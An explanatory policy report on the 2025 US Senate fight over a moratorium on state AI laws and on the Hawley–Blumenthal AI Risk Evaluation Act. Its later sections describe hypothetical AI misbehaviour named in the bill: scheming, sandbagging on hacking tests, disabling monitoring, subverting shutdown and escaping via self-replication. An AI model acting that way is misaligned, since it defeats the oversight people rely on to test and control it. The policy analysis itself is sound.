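MacDonough cleared the provision on 21 June, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). By then its drafters were calling it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy. She reopened her review a few days later, after Democrats objected that the wording could affect the older broadband money. Cruz's committee replied that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t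 Target BEAD Funding*. On 27 June, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she allowed the provision again, provided that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, and Cruz said the issue was settled.

Two lawyers at LawAI, Arnold and Bullock (2025), disagreed. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo they drafted the day before that ruling, they concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also found a less obvious problem, which was that the crucial sentence was worded as a prohibition. It said that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws. In 1992 the Supreme Court had let airlines sue under a similarly worded law to stop states from regulating them. An AI company might likewise have sued to block a state law, so a state that broke the condition would have risked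 losing the law as well as the grant. When they published the memo on 30 June, they noted that the latest text fixed neither problem.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Once the parliamentarian had cleared the provision, opponents had to win a vote on the Senate floor to remove it. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with the Democrats. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, opponents would still need four Republicans to reach 51, because a tied amendment fails.

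On 27 June, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) named four Republicans as the most ardent opponents of the moratorium: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn had written to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to object, and Hawley had signed her letter. John Cornyn of Texas was "concerned" about what would happen to his state's new AI law, but also doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology. Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis were campaigning against the moratorium from outside Congress.

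Winning over any one of the four might therefore have saved the provision, and Blackburn had the most specific demands. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry championed, restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. In May, Blackburn had said that Tennessee needed such protections and that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a national law.

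On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the pause from ten years to five but kept the grant condition. It also exempted several kinds of state law, including those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

But a qualification at the end of the list limited protection to laws that "may address" AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as far as their broader purpose reasonably required. In *The AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) applied this wording to the ELVIS Act. The act is on the list because it concerns a person's voice, but it is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. That burden is arguably "disproportionate", and if so, the act would lose its protection. A law would tend to fail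 this test if it was written specifically to deal with AI.

A court might have avoided this result by applying the qualification only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law" (law that judges make through their decisions). Arnold and Bullock thought this unlikely. The comma between that item and the qualification suggests that the qualification governed the whole list. Judge-made law is also general by nature, so there would be little reason to worry that it might single out AI. Even if a court had disagreed with them, companies would have had good reason to sue.

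Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, interpreted the amendment as broadly as possible. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists dozens of laws and lawsuits that she thought were in danger, including a 1981 Arkansas law against automated telemarketing calls. She called the deal "Section 230 on steroids" because she expected social media companies to claim an undue burden whenever parents or states sued them over harm to children.

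Supporters thought these fears were overblown. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new wording only clarified the earlier text, which had also exempted generally applicable laws. It predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exemption to cover rules that regulated AI without naming it.

The exemptions don't look like much of a victory for Blackburn under either reading. Under the R Street Institute's, she had won a clearer statement of protections that states would have kept anyway, while under Arnold and Bullock's, she had accepted a new test that the ELVIS Act would probably fail. The shorter pause was a real concession, but five years would still have been a long time for states to leave their AI laws unenforced.

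Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the updated text on 30 June, but Blackburn withdrew her support late that day. In a statement reported by CFO Dive, she thanked Cruz but said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". A spokesperson told Axios (2025) that Blackburn now wanted the whole provision removed.

The terms of the deal are better evidence of Blackburn's priorities than the statement. The exemptions she obtained were for children, consumers and performers, and did not mention dangerous capabilities or models that their developers could not control. For about a day, she was prepared to accept a five-year pause on state laws about frontier AI safety to protect laws she cared about more.

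### The vote before dawn

Cantwell had already filed an amendment with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to strike the provision. On Monday night she introduced the same amendment with Blackburn instead. Its operative text, in the U.S. Senate draft, is "Strike section 40012". Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, joined them as a sponsor, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

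The Senate was in a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before a reconciliation bill passes. Cruz formally proposed the compromise text on Blackburn's behalf, although she no longer supported it, and then withdrew it. In a bitter speech, he said the deal would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed "outside interests" and listed opponents including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, note that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also objected.

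Voting began at 4:09 a.m. on 1 July and ended at 4:24, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). The result was 99 to 1, and Cruz voted with the majority.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision. He had announced his retirement that weekend and said it gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The remark was about his decision not to run again and does not explain his vote on AI, but he no longer had to worry about re-election. Later that day, Tillis, Paul and Collins were the only Republicans to vote against the bill itself, which the Senate passed 51 to 50 with Vice President J. D. Vance breaking the tie.

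The bill's narrow margins gave Republican leaders their own reason to drop the moratorium. One more Republican defection would have defeated the whole bill in the Senate. In the House, Greene had promised to oppose any version that contained the moratorium. The final vote there, on 3 July, was 218 to 214, and two switched votes would have defeated the bill by producing a tie. Trump signed it the next day.

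### How to read 99 to 1

The 99–1 vote greatly overstates how firmly Republicans opposed the moratorium. A vote of 51 to 49 would have had the same effect. Before Blackburn's deal with Cruz, opponents had four outspoken Republicans and the likely support of the Democrats, just enough for a majority. The deal threatened to leave them with three Republicans, which could have meant a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. Later the same morning, a Democratic amendment on the White House budget office failed 50 to 50 with the votes of three Republicans: Collins, Paul and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska.

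Even if Blackburn had kept to her deal with Cruz, Collins's vote might have replaced hers on the opposing side, so Cruz could still have lost. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Once Blackburn changed sides a second time, a Republican who voted to keep the provision would almost certainly have lost and would have had to defend the vote at home. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the measure. The most likely explanation for the lopsided result is that some 45 Republicans saw no point in taking that risk when they expected to lose. Cruz's own vote to remove the moratorium is hard to explain any other way, since he had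 defended the idea minutes earlier.

The vote therefore showed how politically risky it had become for a Republican senator to support the moratorium in public. Trump, his technology advisers and the largest companies in the industry had all wanted the measure, yet they could not keep even a sizeable minority of senators behind it. The next amendment, on wind and solar power, failed by 47 votes to 53 on a straight party line, so Republican senators were not in revolt against the president's agenda.

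Most of the 99 senators had not rejected federal preemption itself. Blackburn objected to blocking the states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, which implies she would accept preemption after that. Cantwell also wanted a national framework. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee that had advanced the moratorium, promised to keep working for preemption, and its supporters tried again within months.

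Fear of losing control of AI played some part in the lobbying. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements for conservative audiences that would recall earlier warnings by Republicans, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". The senators who led the fight to strike the provision mostly made other arguments. In her floor speech, Blackburn praised the states for protecting children, entertainers, broadcasters and authors. Cantwell's long list of endangered laws covered deepfakes, rent-setting software, chatbot disclosures and robocalls, but not loss of control.

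The vote still helped people worried about loss of control more than the debate would suggest. Because the amendment only deleted the moratorium, it left every kind of state AI law in place, including kinds its sponsors never mentioned. California was therefore free to enact Senate Bill 53, its frontier AI law, in September.

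## Why Greene, Bannon and other Republicans opposed the moratorium

The amendment that removed the moratorium contained no explanation, so the best evidence of why Republicans opposed it is what they said in interviews, letters and broadcasts between May and July 2025. They talked about states' rights, children, musicians, jobs, censorship and the power of a few companies. Greene came closest to a warning about AI itself when she said nobody knew what it would be able to do in ten years.

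### Greene's two arguments

On 3 June, twelve days after voting for the House bill, Greene admitted on X that she had not known about the AI clause on pages 278 and 279. She promised to vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the clause still in it. Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, replied that reading the bill was her one job, Fox News reported.

In her post, she defended states' rights, writing, "We should be reducing federal power and preserving state power." She also argued that it was dangerous to give AI free rein while tying the states' hands, because people had "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years". She added that even the experts admitted this.

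The arguments would lead to different laws. Someone who cares about states' rights should dislike almost any federal law that displaces state AI laws, however strict, while someone who worries about unknown capabilities could accept one if it were strong enough and Congress kept it up to date. When Fox News called Greene the next day, she made the states' rights argument, saying that the bill "destroys federalism" and that Congress could not allow this whichever party was in charge.

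On 5 June Greene questioned five witnesses about states' rights and the unpredictability of AI at a hearing on the federal government's use of the technology, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. She first asked each of them to say yes or no to whether they supported federalism. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed the moratorium, said yes, but added that Congress also had to protect interstate commerce. Greene replied that the Constitution was clear and had only "one side, state rights or none". She then asked whether the witnesses could predict the future of AI in one, five or ten years. None said they could, and "Not a chance" was the answer from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had already called the moratorium "nutty".

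Greene then turned to her manufacturing district in Georgia and said that people would "go hungry" if the state could not pass laws to protect their jobs. She finished by declaring herself "pro humanity" and "not pro transhumanity", without describing what an unpredictable AI might do to people who tried to stop it. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she also warned that week that AI could raise her district's unemployment rate from 2.8 per cent to one of the highest in the country.

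Some of her other remarks sound more like a fear of losing control. She mentioned Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, while objecting to eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use. She said that seizing people's property "to link the future Skynet" was "not very Republican". On 24 June she told One America News that "humanity is in danger", and RedState (2025) reported that she was talking about job losses. The Markup reported that after the Senate vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now", but she did not explain what humans were safe from.

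Two other Republicans at the 5 June hearing were alarmed about AI. Eli Crane of Arizona spent most of his time on jobs, quoting warnings from Amodei and Bannon that AI would wipe out entry-level office work. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida feared that brain implants would create an enhanced elite. She also said that whoever built the first AI "super weapon" would "essentially control the world", and asked whether the United States should build a "guardian AI" to fight a Chinese one. Luna worried that a rival would build such a system first. Someone who mainly feared losing control of it would be wary of racing to build one.

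Other Republicans disputed Greene's view of federalism. Clay Higgins of Louisiana told the hearing that AI was interstate commerce by nature and that states could still debate and pass AI laws during a pause in enforcement, MeriTalk reported. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he liked local control but that for AI it was "simply not workable". Vice President Vance was torn because his support for state power depended on which state was using it. According to Axios (2025), he did not want California's progressive rules to govern AI, but he did want to protect Nashville's country musicians from having their work stolen.

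### Unknown capabilities and control

Greene's second argument could be read as being about control. If nobody can predict what a system will be able to do, nobody can be sure of stopping it, and a government that promises not to act for ten years makes the problem worse. Stuart Russell gave senators a similar warning in 2023, saying that nobody knows what objectives language models acquire.

This reading is partly right. Greene wanted states to keep their power to respond to whatever AI became, which would include a model that resisted shutdown. Anyone who feared such a model had good reason to welcome her threat to vote no.

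But her argument is about whether the law can keep up with the technology, which would be a problem even if every AI system obeyed its owner. An obedient system could still unexpectedly do most of the work in a Georgia factory. Other opponents also argued that the law would fall behind, without mentioning AI escaping human control. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told The Texas Tribune that new concerns, such as those about the workforce and online safety, would probably emerge over the next ten years.

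Greene's remedy also fits a fear of uncontrollable AI rather poorly. Georgia could do little alone about a model that escaped from a data centre in California. Someone worried about that would probably want a national rule, such as the licensing plan Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023, but Greene wanted less federal power. She may have expected Congress to do nothing and thought state laws were better than none, but she did not make that argument.

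Greene's position is therefore consistent with a fear of losing control of AI, but does not show that she had one. The danger she described most often was unemployment. Nor was her position mainly hostility to the industry, since both her arguments would apply equally to AI from a small start-up, a university or a company that Republicans liked. She told the hearing that she supported many uses of AI.

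### Mike Davis and the *War Room* audience

Davis, who founded the Article III Project, a conservative advocacy group, objected almost entirely to the companies. On *War Room* on 23 June, he told Bannon that the moratorium gave Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives". Florida and Texas had passed laws to make such censorship harder, and he said AI companies could ignore them under the moratorium. His claim was plausible, because the House text's broad definition of automated systems might have included the software that decides which posts people see.

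Davis's other main complaint was about copyright. He said technology companies were taking writers' and artists' work to train their models and using competition with China as an excuse. "They think that we should steal like China to compete against China," he said in the exchange RedState transcribed. He expected this to ruin conservative news sites in particular, because they depended on advertising. He also accused Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple of crushing smaller businesses for decades.

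None of these harms requires an AI system to disobey anyone. To remedy them, Davis wanted to keep state laws about how companies treat users and creators. His copyright complaint would apply to a small developer too, but his other complaints depended on the companies' size and their record with conservatives.

Hawley went on *War Room* the next day. He promised that if opponents could not get the moratorium out of the bill before it reached the Senate floor, they would try again there. But when Blackburn announced her compromise with Cruz that weekend, Bannon assumed the matter was settled.

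According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a July 2025 report for The Verge, Davis telephoned Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June and asked to take over the first hour of the programme. He said the compromise was "actually worse than the original". Once Davis was off the air, Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would back her and that she did not have to compromise. At around 6 p.m. he announced that she had withdrawn her support. A Republican aide was still telling reporters that she was in favour, but two hours later she confirmed Bannon's account.

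Davis says that 3,000 people contacted their senators' offices 9,000 times. If none of those contacts went to Democrats, each Republican senator would have received an average of about 170, enough for an office to notice but not overwhelming.

Davis's approach to the White House may have mattered more. Trump had reportedly approved of the compromise, and a public endorsement could have won back loyal Republicans. Davis told AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite what he described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Lobbyists heard that Trump would make a statement at 1 a.m., but he never did, and by about 4 a.m. the remaining Republican senators had given up.

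Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also said events had gone much as the two men described them on *War Room*. This probably gives them too much credit, since much of the story comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her to abandon the deal. Trump also wanted the whole bill on his desk by 4 July, which gave him a reason to stay out of a quarrel over one clause. The two men clearly made it harder for Republicans to support the compromise, but they may not have changed Blackburn's mind.

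### What Bannon objected to

Bannon's reasons were less consistent than Davis's. In June he said on his programme that AI was "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and that "It must be stopped", Salon reported. After the vote he told Nguyen, "I'm not against AI", but said he opposed "completely unregulated AI driven by four people" who did not put the country's interests first. The four were Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks, and he later added Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind.

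The June statement could have come from someone who thought AI was too dangerous for anyone to build. The July one suggests that different people and some rules might make it acceptable. His list of names includes both Sacks, who championed the moratorium in the White House, and Amodei, who runs a company that favours binding safety rules. Grouping them together makes much more sense as an attack on a powerful class of people than as a judgement about AI policy.

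Bannon also made a more ordinary complaint about the grant condition, saying that Cruz would have forced Republican states to choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them rural internet access. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that on the night of the vote Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go a decade without regulation. He did not say what the regulation should contain, so either a rule requiring developers to prove that they could shut down a model or a law that only protected musicians would have answered his complaint.

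### Hawley, Blackburn and the governors

Hawley was among the first Republican senators to attack the moratorium, and he framed his objection in terms of individual rights. In NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*, he asked whether people did not have a right to protect their personal data, and artists their songs and writing. "I thought we were the party of individual rights," he said. *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue* (Whitford and Hughes, 2025) reports that he later called the measure "extremely broadly written". The Western Journal also quotes him raising the question "as a matter of federalism".

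Hawley did not mention workers, the first of his four priorities in 2023, in his answer to NOTUS. His argument was still consistent with his earlier work, because he wanted individuals to be able to sue companies that took something from them. They could sue a small developer just as well, but lawsuits like these would do nothing about a model that copied itself. In the interview, Hawley could have objected that the moratorium would make it hard for states to test for that danger, but he did not.

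A week after the vote, Blackburn (2025) explained herself at more length in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. She listed copyright infringement, copied voices and likenesses, and AI-generated images of sexual abuse. She praised Tennessee's protections for musicians and a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. In nearly all of these cases, a person uses AI to harm someone else. She wanted states to try different solutions so that Congress could later choose the best as a national standard.

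Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that she briefly supported the compromise partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her children's online safety bill.

The Republican governors (2025) who wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June were friendlier to the industry. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group of 17, which included the governors of Greene's, Hawley's and Blackburn's states. They supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and said that state laws could protect consumers while encouraging the industry. They wanted to protect citizens from "the misuse of artificial intelligence", and cited fake sexual images, copied likenesses, copyright, and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI.

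The governors' complaint was that Congress was taking away the states' authority without a public debate and before the federal rules meant to replace state laws existed. They also wrote that AI would change jobs and ways of life and "rebuild how we as a people function", a broad claim about its power similar to Greene's. Their letter did not attack Big Tech, but Sanders did after the vote, writing on social media, "This is how you take on big tech!"

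Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was more worried from the start about corporate power and who would hold companies to the law. At a briefing with Blackburn on 18 June, he said the moratorium would leave Americans "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech" for ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). In a statement accompanying *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), he called for states to act as checks on what might be "the most powerful corporations in human history". He also spoke of AI's "incredible promise".

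Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was most concerned about children. She had worked as a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, and told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Texas had just passed AI laws that the moratorium would have put at risk, and its legislature would not meet in regular session again for two years. Unlike Greene, she wanted some federal rules, limited to national security and interstate commerce. Those limits would still allow federal control of the most dangerous models, although Paxton did not say so.

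### The part AI safety groups played

Groups that worry about advanced AI were active throughout the fight, but they often used arguments that Republican senators already accepted. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress on states' rights and consumer protection. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, compared the moratorium to free trade agreements, which he said also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people". The comparison was well suited to populists, many of whom blame such agreements for closing American factories.

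The Alliance for Secure AI was more direct. It planned advertisements about AI "going rogue" for viewers of Newsmax and Fox News's streaming service. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, later told Woolf that the real issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos". He described a belief that God made humans in his own image and that nothing should supersede them. That belief is closer to a fear of losing control than anything Hawley or Blackburn said about the moratorium. But Steinhauser was describing other people's beliefs, and his organisation depends on conservatives sharing its concerns.

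The safety groups' most useful contribution was probably legal analysis. At 9:55 p.m. on the Sunday of the compromise, Arnold and Bullock published their argument that it would fail to protect the laws it was supposed to exempt. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, Transformer reports. Bannon and Davis were soon warning of a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and creators. The Senate Commerce Committee included their comment in a list of reactions. Davis, a lawyer, may have found the problem himself. He and Bannon also had an audience ready to telephone the Senate.

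Few, if any, of the elected Republicans who fought the moratorium seem to have described an AI system that people could not stop. Greene came closest when she mentioned Skynet, but she was talking about land. One of the plainest references to such fears came from Sacks, who supported the moratorium. He said it would help to prevent "AI Doomerism", which he described as a growing force on the American and European left.

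Thierer, who was on the losing side, told AP that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had been "the differentiating factor". This explanation fits Davis and Skrmetti well, but it fits Greene and the governors less well because they had objections that did not depend on disliking the companies.

Transformer credits the safety groups with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but calls the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. It also bets that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws like Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Nobody can test that, but the reasons Republicans gave make it plausible. A narrower moratorium would have left alone the states' laws on children, musicians, fake images and personal data. Davis and Skrmetti would then have had much less to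 complain about, and Blackburn almost nothing, though both of Greene's arguments would still have applied.

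## July to October 2025: Hawley's AI bills and the Risk Evaluation Act

After the moratorium failed, Hawley moved from defending state AI laws to proposing federal ones. Between July and early November 2025 he sponsored or co-sponsored five AI bills. One of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), deals directly with loss of control. He introduced it with Blumenthal on 29 September as S. 2938. It would forbid developers to release the most powerful models unless they took part in a government testing programme. The other four bills concern personal data, harm from defective AI products, chatbots for children, and layoffs.

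The Trump administration, by contrast, put innovation and removing barriers ahead of safety measures in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

### Which systems and developers the Act covers

The Act applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. Training a covered model from scratch therefore takes a large data centre and a lot of money.

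This threshold measures how much computing was used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, a later model may be able to do the same things with less computing and fall below the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law, which would require the agreement of both houses of Congress and normally the president.

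The Act would affect more than the few companies that can train such a model. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" one for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It does not exempt small firms, so a start-up that heavily retrained a large, freely downloadable model would have the same duties as the company that first built it.

These duties would probably not apply to the federal government. The Act defines a developer as a "person" without defining that word, and American courts normally presume that "person" does not include the federal government.

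### What developers would have to do

Within 90 days of the Act becoming law, the Energy Department would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Covered developers would have to take part. On request they would also have to hand over:

- the system's underlying code
- the data they used to train it
- its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with which someone else could run a copy
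- the interface engine or other software through which the system operates
- detailed information about its training and design

Nobody could "deploy" a covered system without meeting these obligations. The Act uses that word for selling the system, releasing it as open source, or otherwise giving outsiders access to it. Since a company gives its customers access every day, the ban would seem to apply to covered models already on the market as well as new ones.

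The department would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause various kinds of harm. The tests would include attacks by red teams, people who try to break a system's safeguards to find its weaknesses. These teams would need skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors". Independent outsiders would also assess the systems where feasible. The department would then give each developer a formal report on the risks it found and draw up recommendations for containing them.

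Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell access to it. The department asks for the weights and training data. Refusing is itself a violation, and the company cannot lawfully release the model until it complies. Suppose instead that the company hands everything over and cooperates with the tests, and the model tries to disable its monitoring software in one trial out of twenty. The department reports this and recommends precautions, but the company may release the model immediately without taking any of them.

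The Act falls short of pre-deployment approval because the government would test the model but would have no stated power to reject it. Nor does the Act require the department to finish its tests before a release. It also contains no safety criteria for a model to meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria".

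The Act also does not define "participate", and much would depend on how the Energy Secretary interpreted it. A strict Secretary could insist that a developer had not participated until every test was complete, while one who disliked the programme could count a completed form as participation.

### The fine and the ban

Anyone who broke these rules would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. That is very little for a leading developer: if a company had revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the minimum fine would be about 0.7 per cent of its daily revenue.

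The ban on deployment could cost far more than the fine. If a new model were going to bring in a fifth of the same company's revenue, each day of delay would cost it about $27 million in sales. A company facing that loss would have a strong reason to give the department what it asked for, even if the fine alone would not have persuaded it.

This assumes that the company obeys the law. If it released the model anyway, the only penalty in the Act would be the same fine. But paying it would not make the release lawful, and the Act sets no maximum, so the fine could rise well above $1 million a day. Banks, hospitals and government agencies might also hesitate to build services on a model that its developer was selling illegally. A court order to withdraw the model would be more reliable than the fine or customers' reluctance. The Act does not specify who could ask for such an order, but Congress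 could fix that by adding a sentence or two.

The minimum fine would hit small companies much harder. A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue that had modified a covered model would owe more than a year's revenue by the sixth day. A bill meant only to punish the technology giants would have tied the penalty to a company's size, for example by setting it as a percentage of sales.

### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

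Under the Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
2. departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
3. changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
4. operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
5. pursues goals different from the ones they intended
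6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

Only the entry on oversight and shutdown clearly describes a system that people may be unable to stop. Any one of the seven entries is enough to meet the definition, so a chatbot that answered in English after a user had asked for French would qualify, even if the company could fix it in an afternoon.

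The breadth has some use, because a model that ignores small instructions or slightly exceeds its permissions may be showing early signs of a more serious fault. But the programme is supposed to collect data on how likely such incidents are. If it counted every disobeyed instruction, nearly every model would score very high, and the few that tried to avoid shutdown would be hard to pick out. The department would have to sort the cases by severity, which the Act does not tell it to do.

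The Act defines "scheming behavior" more tightly, as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model would meet this definition if it deliberately failed a test of its hacking skills so that its developer would release it with fewer restrictions. The definition is close to how AI safety researchers use the word, and it describes a danger that could arise without a hostile or greedy company creating it on purpose. This danger helps explain why the Act would have outsiders test the models, since a developer's own assurances might be worthless if its model could deceive it.

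The Act also defines artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work. Hawley and Blumenthal set a lower bar for ability, requiring only that a system match or exceed people "across most domains or tasks". But the system must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify or improve itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses serious risks to humanity. A system qualifies if it has all three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. A system that far exceeded people at everything else but could not modify itself, or easily be given that ability, would therefore not qualify.

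### The plan for permanent rules

The testing programme would have to be set up within 90 days of the Act becoming law, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the Act becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year.

The plan would have to summarise what the tests had found about self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the use of AI to develop better AI. This was more specific than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework, which had not said what developers should test for. The plan would also recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. It would propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, since training a dangerous model in secret would still require a very large number of chips.

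If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to offer Congress options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Nationalisation would put the technology in the government's hands, one of the outcomes Hawley had described as a nightmare in July 2023. Sponsoring a study of the idea does not mean he had changed his mind, but the clause is odd if he was worried only about concentrated power. The Act does not mention breaking up the largest companies, which he had urged in his 2021 book.

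### One definition for several fears

The department would look for "adverse AI incidents". These include loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn a system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure such as power grids. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". An attempt to cause any of these would also count.

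AI can cause job losses without malfunctioning, and it is unclear how a tester would measure that risk. A red team can give a model the chance to disable its own off switch and record what it does. No similar experiment will show whether the model will cause unemployment in Ohio, because that depends on employers, wages, interest rates and the model's price.

Combining the harms made political sense. A Republican who had never thought about AI scheming could support the bill because of jobs or China, and a Democrat could support it because of civil liberties. Politicians could also emphasize whichever danger suited their audience.

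When Hawley and Blumenthal launched the Risk Evaluation Act, they gave the press a memo that mentioned loss-of-control scenarios and weaponisation by adversaries, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. The two senators' statements did not mention loss of control. In his, which FedScoop printed at greater length, Hawley began by saying that the risks from "Big Tech companies" were growing "unchecked and underreported". He then said that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal spoke of threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

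The bill is better evidence of concern about loss of control than anything Hawley said in launching it. It defines scheming and requires a study of self-replication, which a politician who wanted only to attack the companies would not have needed. But those clauses may have come from his co-sponsor, Blumenthal, who had asked the scientists in July 2023 whether the law should require a way to shut systems down. The text does not show which senator or adviser wanted them, though Hawley was at least willing to be the lead sponsor of a bill that included them.

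### Supporters and critics

Groups worried about advanced AI liked the bill. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it after a year in which Congress had mostly debated whether to remove AI rules. Carson argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could "supersede human intelligence", Congress needs to get serious about overseeing it. People can accept this argument without believing the prediction, because a company that tells its investors it is building something cleverer than people has little reason to object when the government acts on that claim. The group's announcement described the tests as covering weaponisation and loss of control, and left out the clause on jobs and competition that the senators had stressed.

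The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction, was even more enthusiastic. A post from its governance team, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (MIRI, 2025), called the bill "an exciting step" and praised it for focusing on the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. The post said that the information the government gained from examining frontier models would help officials act quickly later. It also said that setting a precedent for imposing even small costs on AI development would be useful.

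One of the two important gaps MIRI found is that the bill has no international provisions, although a superintelligence built in another country would threaten Americans just as much. The post suggested that the permanent plan also cover how the United States could make sure nobody was building one abroad, most likely through verifiable international agreements.

The other gap is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they trained a model or used it inside the company. The Act's ban covers only access from outside. A company could run thousands of copies of an untested model on its own computers, writing software and designing the next model, and this would not count as deployment under the Act. This is a serious omission in a bill about loss of control, because a model that can copy itself might escape from its developer's computers before any customer uses it.

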